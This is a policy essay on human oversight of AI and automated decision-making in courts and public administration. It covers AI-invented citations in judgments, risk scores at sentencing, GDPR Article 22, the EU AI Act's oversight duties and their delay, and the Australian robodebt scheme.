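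The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check, but it burdens parties who did nothing wrong. The bank had not cited the fake cases, yet the tribunal had to start again on an application it had accepted almost two years earlier. In FJL v TGO, the rule would have cancelled enforcement of an order that all three appeal judges thought was right, and left two children's schooling uncertain in the middle of the year. Sheehan's approach of weighing how serious the breach was seems fairer, though it gives the losing side more to argue about.

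### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, among other errors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had banned generative AI in his chambers. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern still used ChatGPT for research, which also broke the school's rules. The resulting draft went onto the public record before it had been through the usual checks, and defence lawyers pointed out its mistakes three weeks later. Neals had announced the ban only orally and has since put it in writing.

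In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an emergency order, and the order went out without the normal review. Wingate (2025) now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and has staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases is a good idea because it exposes citations to cases that don't exist. It helps less when the draft misdescribes a real case, unless someone also reads the printout.

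Both judges had a review process, and both said the failure occurred because a draft skipped it. That is some evidence for verification, since the checks might have worked if anyone had carried them out. But a court that relies on verification also has to make it difficult to issue an unverified order. For example, its filing system could reject an order until a second person has signed off on the citations.

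### What the different rules ask of judges

The Indian bans are meant to protect public confidence as well as accuracy. Gujarat's chief justice, Sunita Agarwal, said the policy aimed to prevent anything that might erode public trust or make decision-making vulnerable, LiveLaw reports. Judges and staff who break the policy face personal liability and disciplinary sanctions, according to a summary of the Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*. Kerala's policy, issued in July 2025, was the first of the three. It allows only tools approved by the High Court or the Supreme Court and requires courts to log every use, including how the output was verified, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025).

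India's Supreme Court wants "a human in the loop at every stage", but did not think a judgment could settle the details. It said regulations were already under discussion and that their success would depend on the will of judges and lawyers to apply AI with care.

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American state courts, favours basing the level of supervision on the risk of each use. A tool that formats a document needs little supervision, while one that could affect someone's liberty needs a great deal. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the center has also built a practice environment where judges can test tools before using them on real cases. UNESCO's final guidelines of December 2025 are broader, giving courts principles such as human oversight and auditability and leaving each country to turn them into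 rules.

Rules graded by risk fit the mother's case better than a single rule for "AI", because a wrong finding about where she lived would have far more serious consequences than a wrong page number. But a task's name is not enough to determine its risk. Summarizing sounds like office work, yet a summary that omits the payslip can decide the case.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Well before language models existed, American courts had to decide how much a judge may rely on a machine. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the tool's maker kept its method secret. He also argued that figures about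 groups of offenders could not justify an individual sentence.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own. Any report that includes a score must also warn the judge that the tool's method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

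The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Neither Loomis nor an appeal court could test that claim, and even the judge might not know whether it was true. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even though they were free to ignore it. An appeal court can check that a judge has written down independent reasons, but not whether the judge thought of them before or after seeing the score.

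### Whether editing a draft is judging

A drafting system raises the same difficulty for the whole judgment. Frankfurt's local court has tested a tool called Frauke on claims over delayed flights. It picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests standard passages that the judge assembles into a ruling. In 2023, Taiwan's judicial authorities announced a more ambitious system that would draft judgments in drink-driving and some fraud cases for judges to revise. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, introduced in November 2025, drafts the whole award in low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. A trained human arbitrator then reviews and finalises it.

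These systems are easiest to defend where the facts are few and the judge can check them. A judge can compare the flight number Frauke gives with the ticket in seconds. Using AI in the construction disputes is also easier to justify because both sides agree to it. The mother suing the benefits office has not agreed to it, and she would have little choice if the court offered her either a quick AI draft or a two-year wait.

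Judges have long used drafts by other people. Milo describes writing the first draft of an award as a young assistant in 1999. The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, had told Milo his views on the dispute and how to set them out. Reynolds then restructured the draft and changed its substance. The losing company claimed that Reynolds had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. Its test was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

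By that test, editing an AI draft can count as judging, but the order of work matters. Reynolds formed his views first. A judge who begins with a finished draft is in the same position as the benefits official who sees the AI's recommendation before opening the file. The amount of editing is weak evidence of who made the decision. Suppose the draft finds that the mother left the country, and cites the flight booking. One judge might correct a date, soften a harsh sentence and add a paragraph on costs, so that half the words are new, without ever asking whether she boarded the plane. Another might read the evidence, decide against the mother for good reasons and then accept the draft unchanged.

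Deciding first doesn't solve everything. Sheehan quotes an earlier Quebec ruling that judges often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to write the reasons. A human assistant who can't justify the decision may tell the judge, but a language model will often produce a fluent argument for whichever side it is asked to support, so the judge may lose that warning. To reduce this risk, the judge could write the central part of the reasoning unaided and use AI for the procedural history and the summary of each side's case. The judge could also ask the model for the best judgment the other way and see whether it is just as convincing.

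That would be too much trouble for a routine flight claim, but it seems a reasonable minimum for the mother's case, because the result depends on a disputed fact and she could lose money she needs.

### Which rules courts can enforce

In all the rulings described above that contained invented material, someone outside the judge's office pointed out the errors, usually a lawyer for the losing side. This is an unreliable way to enforce a ban. Saxena reports that speakers on a conference panel described three-quarters of litigants as appearing without a lawyer. The mother would probably not know how to look up a precedent, and might assume that a judge's citations were real. Opperman considers invented authorities worse when a judge introduces them, because no opponent checks the judge's work before it becomes a ruling.

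Detection also depends on the AI making things up, so a ban enforced this way misses judges who use better tools or check their drafts. Suppose judges under a ban secretly use AI to draft 100 judgments. If one draft in ten contains an invented case, and the losing side checks the citations half the time, the court will learn of about five. If a better model invents a case in only one draft in 100, the court will probably learn of none, although the judges are relying on AI just as heavily.

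A total ban is also hard to obey. Neals points out that ordinary legal research tools now have built-in AI that users can't avoid. His staff's citation checker also contains AI. A Punjab judge who stops using ChatGPT may still break the ban on AI research by searching a standard database. Gujarat's narrower ban on using AI for reasoning and drafting avoids this problem, but a supervisor who sees only the finished judgment can't tell whether the judge used AI to polish the language or to supply the reasoning.

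Bans are still useful because they tell interns and new clerks what not to do and make discipline simpler when a breach is discovered. They may also reduce AI use, but nobody knows by how much, since judges have little reason to admit to using it. Saxena mentions a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County in which only 10% to 12% responded, and most were unwilling to discuss AI. Sawicki (2026), in *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, says some American courts have unwritten policies that amount to "don't ask, don't tell". That may be the worst arrangement, because judges use the tools without training and nobody checks the results.

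A rule that lets judges use AI if they verify its output is easier to enforce when the court provides the tool and keeps a record of its use. An auditor can then compare the AI's draft with the final judgment and check whether the judge opened the evidence before requesting the draft. Without records, the rule is as hard to enforce as a ban. In March 2026, a California appeal court was able to reprimand a trial judge for signing an order with unchecked citations because it was clear from the citations themselves that the judge had not checked them.

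Disclosure would help people like the mother, who can't see the court's records, but few courts require it. Webber Wentzel notes that judges in England generally need not describe their preparatory work and that New Zealand tells its judges they need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 state that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted. South Africa's unpublished draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule of this kind anywhere. It argues that without such a rule a litigant can hardly ever prove that a machine decided her case, because the law keeps judges' deliberations secret and presumes that judges honour their oath.

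The main objection to disclosure is that it punishes people for being honest. The company that Reynolds ruled against learned of his assistant's draft from his detailed bill, and fought him all the way to the Supreme Court of Appeal. If every judge who admits to using AI faces an appeal, judges will stop admitting it. A court could reduce that risk by ruling that disclosed use of an approved tool for a permitted task is not in itself a ground of appeal, and that concealing a material use is misconduct.

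None of these rules would stop a judge who wants to misuse AI, for instance by requesting drafts against the mother until one looks convincing. A log on the court's system would record the repeated requests, but the judge could make them on a private phone. The mother's best protection then is an appeal court that examines the evidence afresh, as Opperman did, because it doesn't need to know how the judge produced the ruling.

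Misuse by whoever controls the tool is more worrying. If a government ministry supplied the drafting system, it could make every draft slightly more favourable to the benefits office, and each judge would see only a plausible draft. The ministry could also use the logs to see how judges reach their decisions. South Africa's judges have resolved to keep ownership and control of the AI systems their courts use, which removes the most obvious route for such interference. That control doesn't protect people from officials who make similar decisions outside the courts. In August 2026 a tax officer in Gujarat admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent judgments, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026). The state's policy for judges did not cover him, so the High Court ordered tax officials to follow separate AI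 instructions or risk contempt of court.

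## What the law requires of governments and companies

The rules that courts write for judges don't cover tax officers, benefits clerks or insurers, but laws on data protection and AI cover many of them. These laws mostly either restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, or let the machine take part but give its developer and its user duties meant to ensure that a person can oversee it.

### Decisions a machine makes alone

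The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a family's child benefit has a legal effect, and refusing someone a loan is usually significant enough. The article does not mention AI, so it covers simple data matching as well as language models.

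Regulators treat the article as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although it is worded as a right. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes it as a ban. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

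A benefits office will nearly always need such a law, because it has no contract with the mother and her consent would mean little if she would lose the money by refusing. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as political opinions, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Organisations often share a decision, which can make it unclear who made it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could reply that it had not calculated the score.

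In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that otherwise nobody could give the woman the information she was legally entitled to, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

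### Adding a nominal human

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a clerk must click "approve" before each payment stops, the office can say that a human made the decision. Article 22 and its right to human intervention then no longer apply, which would leave the mother worse off than if the office had admitted that the machine decided.

European regulators tried to close this loophole in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had used software to detect suspected fraud and then deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in some of the decisions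 was little more than symbolic.

The SCHUFA judgment narrows the loophole further, but its test is difficult to apply because even a careful reviewer will follow a good tool most of the time. A court would have to ask what information the reviewer had, how long she took and what happened when she disagreed with the tool. The office, not the mother, holds the records needed to answer those questions.

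Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, look at all the available data and take other factors into account.

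Under the Act, a nominal human role does not count as human involvement, but the Act also drops the general ban on fully automating significant decisions. A British organisation may now automate most of these decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restriction remains mainly for sensitive data. People who would never think to complain lose protection under this change. However, it may also give organisations less reason to have staff approve decisions just to disguise automation, since they can now lawfully admit to it.

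### Plans to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal left the exceptions largely unchanged, but it would let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could take the decision. That would help lenders and insurers considerably, but it would hardly help a benefits office, which has no contract with the people it pays.

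Member state governments in the Council were wary. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EDRi network welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, again referred to a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory notes still said that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could take, provided it chooses the least intrusive of equally effective systems.

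By June the subject was receiving less attention. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the Council's presidency, lists about 17 simplifications of data protection and cookie rules without mentioning Article 22. It also records complaints that nobody had assessed the impact of the proposals. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* includes Article 22 among the main changes. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, and the existing Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

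The campaign group Liberties cites the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal is a good reason to be careful with automated systems that flag people for fraud, but it is a weaker argument for Article 22, because Dutch officials took part in many of those cases and the article was already in force for some of them.

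### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act uses the second technique, applying its duties to "high-risk" systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. The listed uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, hiring, assessing evidence for the police, and helping judges research and apply the law. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as a tool that assesses a family by its travel would.

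Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should reduce the risks from normal use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The more serious the risk and the more the system does by itself, the stronger the oversight measures must be. The provider builds some of these into the system and tells the user, whom the Act calls the deployer, to put others in place.

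The system must then enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly. The benefits official would need to know that a flight booking does not prove a departure.
- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might be enough to satisfy this clause, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI even after a warning.
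- They must be able to interpret the output correctly, so "high risk" should come with an explanation of what the risk is and how the system measures it.
- They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all.
- They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

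Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the benefits office. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system may be putting people's rights at risk, the office must suspend it and alert the provider and the regulator. The office must also tell the mother that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about her. If the Act requires a system to be registered in the EU's database, public bodies may not use it unless it is registered there.

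The two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs. If the Act had applied, HMRC would have had difficulty showing that its temporary staff, who could not carry out the payroll check, met the clause on competence. But a deployer can meet much of Article 26 with documents, such as a training certificate and a job description that says "authority to override", and still give the official 1.4 minutes per file. The required "support" ought to include enough time, and a regulator could read it that way. Neither article expressly requires the deployer to measure how many of the system's mistakes its reviewers catch.

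The AI Act also has gaps that Article 22 does not. A program that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI, so the Act could exclude a simple travel match. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The delay to December 2027

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force less than a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including justice and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028.

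The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Enforcing the duties anyway would have raised costs with little benefit. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also identifies standards as a major problem. The argument is persuasive for Article 14, because a developer told to make a system "effectively" overseeable, with no standard to follow and no regulator to ask, might build the wrong thing and have to rebuild it.

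The argument for postponement is much weaker for Article 26. An office does not need a technical standard to train reviewers and give them authority, or to tell a mother that AI was involved in her case. The EU could have postponed the developers' duties and kept some of the deployers' simpler ones on schedule.

The rules for existing systems are also open to objection. The duties apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. Public authorities must make such systems comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but private companies have no such deadline. A lender could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely. It could also install new copies, since the amendment extends the exemption to later units of the same model. Developers therefore have a reason to sell systems before December 2027 and then avoid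 significant design changes, even those that would make the systems safer.

Critics of regulation are also dissatisfied with the amendment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment delayed them without fixing this. If Raposo is right, the same argument will return in 2027. The delay is useful only if the missing guidance and standards are completed. The amendment calls on the Commission to have them ready in time but does not specify what happens if they are late.

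The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment did not postpone other parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models and most transparency duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

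Until the AI Act's duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR protects people, but only against decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an official reads the file, she is involved enough to take the case outside Article 22, even if she is poorly trained and does not understand the tool. During this period, neither article addresses her poor training or her difficulty understanding the tool.

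### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like either of these. Federal agencies follow White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It calls an AI use "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work.

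The memorandum is an instruction from the executive to itself, so claimants generally cannot sue to enforce it, and a later administration can withdraw it. An older rule that has nothing to do with AI may protect them better. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer people a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments they depend on, so those who ask for a hearing keep their payments until a person has heard their case.

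Some states have gone further. California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of meaningful human involvement. From January 2027, companies that use automated tools for significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care must notify people, give them access to information about how the tool was used, and often let them opt out, unless a human is properly involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements can be checked, but the rules do not cover state agencies.

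Montana's 2025 law covers government and requires a responsible human to review AI recommendations that could affect people's rights. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would let people appeal many automated decisions to a human where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. The state health insurance laws that followed the reports about Cigna apply only to that industry.

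### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

All these rules apply to decisions, but an Australian case shows that it can be unclear whether anyone has made one. In 2014 Pintarich, a taxpayer with a large debt, received a letter from the tax office offering to settle his account for a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed the interest because nobody had decided to cancel it. An officer had entered some details into a template, and the computer had produced wording that the officer said he had not intended.

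In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), two of three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They thought a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and here there was only the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions.

The majority had a practical concern that a clerical error should not automatically cost the public a large sum, but their rule puts the risk of the error on the person who relied on the letter. The rule could also make the most automated processes the hardest to challenge, because if no human thought about a case, there may be no decision for a court to review. Kerr's view avoids this problem but binds agencies to some letters they did not mean to send.

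Australia's welfare law treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's secretary, so a claimant can appeal against it in the usual way. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the country's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs.

### One stopped payment under three laws

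Suppose an AI system recommends stopping the mother's child benefit because she appears to have left the country. A clerk approves the recommendation after 20 seconds, without opening the payroll record, and the payment stops the same day.

If the office is in an EU country, a court would probably find that the decision was solely automated. The clerk had not considered the relevant data, and spending only 20 seconds on a decision suggests that she rarely does. The office would then have broken Article 22 unless a law authorises such decisions and contains safeguards. The mother can ask for meaningful information about how the system reached its result. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used, and that a formula alone is not enough. The mother can also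 sue for harm she can prove, such as a late-rent charge, or complain to the data protection authority, which can order the office to stop. She would usually have to use the ordinary benefits appeal to get the benefit back.

If the clerk had opened the payroll record and misread it, Article 22 would probably not apply, and the mother would have only that appeal. The AI Act will eventually add a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. That right has not been postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. She therefore probably could not use it before December 2027.

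In Britain, the office could lawfully have let the machine decide, assuming it used no sensitive data. Since the clerk's approval was not meaningful, the office owes the mother the safeguards for automated decisions. It must tell her about the decision, hear her side, and have a human look again if she asks. If the office had written that an officer made the decision, she might never have learned of these rights. She can complain to the data protection regulator. Separately, she can ask for the benefit decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to a tribunal, which can restore the money. But the 2025 Act does not require the office to wait for her reply before it stops paying.

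Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, also covers systems that only assist an official. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. At every level, the department must publish the questionnaire's result and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

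So the mother's right to a human decision depends largely on the system's level. If the department reasons that it can always repay her, it may choose answers that lead to level two, where the 20-second approval is more than the directive requires. If it considers what a month without money does to a family, it may arrive at level three. The scoring also gives credit for safeguards, which can lower a system's level and remove the requirement for a human decision. The directive is government policy and gives her no separate right to compensation. She would use the benefit's own appeal or ask a court to review whether the decision was reasonable and fair, and could cite the department's breach of its own rules.

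The EU's approach gives her the strongest formal protection, because the office must find a legal basis before it automates. The British and Canadian approaches make it clearer who is deciding. In all three, the way to get her money back is the ordinary appeal, which existed long before AI and comes after the payment has stopped.

These laws protect better than individual review does against the minister who wants to target opposition families. Choosing people by their political opinions uses sensitive data, so it would be very hard to justify in the EU and Britain, however accurate the travel match was. Once the AI Act's duties apply, EU whistleblower law will also protect an official who reports a breach of them. But nobody can use the law against the list until someone finds out about it.

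## Checks on the institution that uses the AI

People can discover a list like the minister's only if someone can examine why the institution adopted a system, how it uses the system, and whether it should stop. This is called institutional oversight. Green argued in 2022 that institutional oversight should replace the review of individual decisions as the main safeguard on government algorithms.

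### What 41 policies assume

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten about risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They don't define "meaningful" precisely, but suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other evidence.

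In Green's view, all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. Officials who are allowed to override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust bad recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

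The evidence described earlier is more mixed than this. Judges in Wisconsin made fewer errors than they would have by following the tool's recommendations, and some child-welfare screeners noticed faulty scores. Green's practical demand is that an agency show that its own reviewers can do the job before it relies on them. This demand doesn't depend on people always failing, and none of the 41 policies required agencies to meet it.

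Green also argues that these policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame for them onto the staff who use them. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had given him an unreliable system. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion for staff to review.

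Green finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling, which let Wisconsin judges see a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it sometimes does, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to influence sentencing.

These examples show agencies using human review as a defence, though they don't prove that the agencies would have given up their tools without it. But part of the argument holds even if reviewers are excellent. If a perfect reviewer corrected every false match in a system built to watch a city's Black residents, the system would be harder to criticise. Careful review could likewise make the minister's list look like good administration.

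### Justification, then approval

Green's remedy has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must justify it in a written report. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate they are. For other uses, the report would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm could do most of the decision-making if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

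If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they do so. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing practitioners, and then monitoring results after adoption. HMRC's travel match would have been a mixed case, because it needed little discretion but relied on weak evidence, so HMRC would have had to test the version it intended to run.

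In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. Green offers two models for this. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want, and the elected council discusses the report in public and votes. US federal agencies making regulations must publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded. Because commenters can't reject a proposal as a council can, Green's "approval" would be closer to consultation at the national level unless the legislature also voted.

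An elected body can approve a harmful system. Many voters may not mind if an agency treats benefit claimants harshly, and councillors usually know less about a product than the company selling it. Australia's Cabinet approved robodebt, but the proposal it saw did not disclose that the scheme would use income averaging. Approval is a weak check when the people who want a system also write the report on it and nobody else examines that report.

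Green doesn't say how long approval should take. Federal rulemaking often takes more than a year, during which a developer may replace its model several times. Requiring a vote on every version would leave agencies stuck with old models, but a single vote on "AI for benefits" would let them change almost anything afterwards. A sensible compromise would be to approve the system's purpose, the data it may use, and a maximum error rate, and to require a new vote to change any of them.

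Green also does not address secret or urgent uses. A public report on how an agency selects suspects for surveillance might teach suspects how to avoid being selected. A closed court or a legislative committee could approve such a system instead. The public would learn less, but the decision would still involve someone outside the minister's control. In an emergency, an agency could start using the system at once, under a permission that expires after 30 days unless the approving body votes to renew it.

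### How robodebt got past its checks

Australia's welfare agency was matching tax and benefit records long before robodebt. The matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff investigated only roughly 20,000 of the riskiest because investigating the rest by hand cost too much. From 2016 robodebt, a largely automated system, took over, using averaged income when people did not supply their own figures. Claimants now had to disprove debts that officials previously had to establish. At its peak the system sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of cases staff had investigated in a year before.

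The Robodebt scheme would have been easiest to stop before Cabinet approved it, when government lawyers had already advised that averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals to ministers come with any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and state whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees with it. This would have worked better than Green's written justification alone, because the officials who hid the averaging from Cabinet could also have left it out of a public report.

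Better letters would also have exposed the error. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), the notices did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. A letter that said "we have assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have shown many of them the mistake at once. Some people got no useful warning. Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

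Appeals repeatedly found the error. The royal commission counted 431 cases, starting in 2016, in which a tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had averaged the person's income, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The department did not appeal against the rulings it lost, though an appeal might have led to a binding judgment, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The 545 decisions were fewer than two per thousand people affected.

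The royal commission recommended that the department bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of its senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. Publication would have let claimants cite earlier successful cases. An official had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission wanted officials to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and wanted the Ombudsman to have stronger powers to obtain information. These powers are useful only if the Ombudsman doubts what officials say. Departments could also leave unwelcome legal advice in draft indefinitely, so the commission recommended giving them three months to finalise it or record why they had not.

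In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, announced a court challenge to the averaging. In November the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and in May 2020 it scrapped the scheme. One person's case stopped the averaging after hundreds of tribunal rulings had failed to, because the orders addressed the method and the government could not quietly ignore them.

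By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Officials had suggested it would save A$1.5 billion. The royal commission put its net cost at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party. A court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported, which gives an average of about A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

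No official will face prosecution over the two findings of serious corrupt conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was not enough. It also says the government has carried out the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

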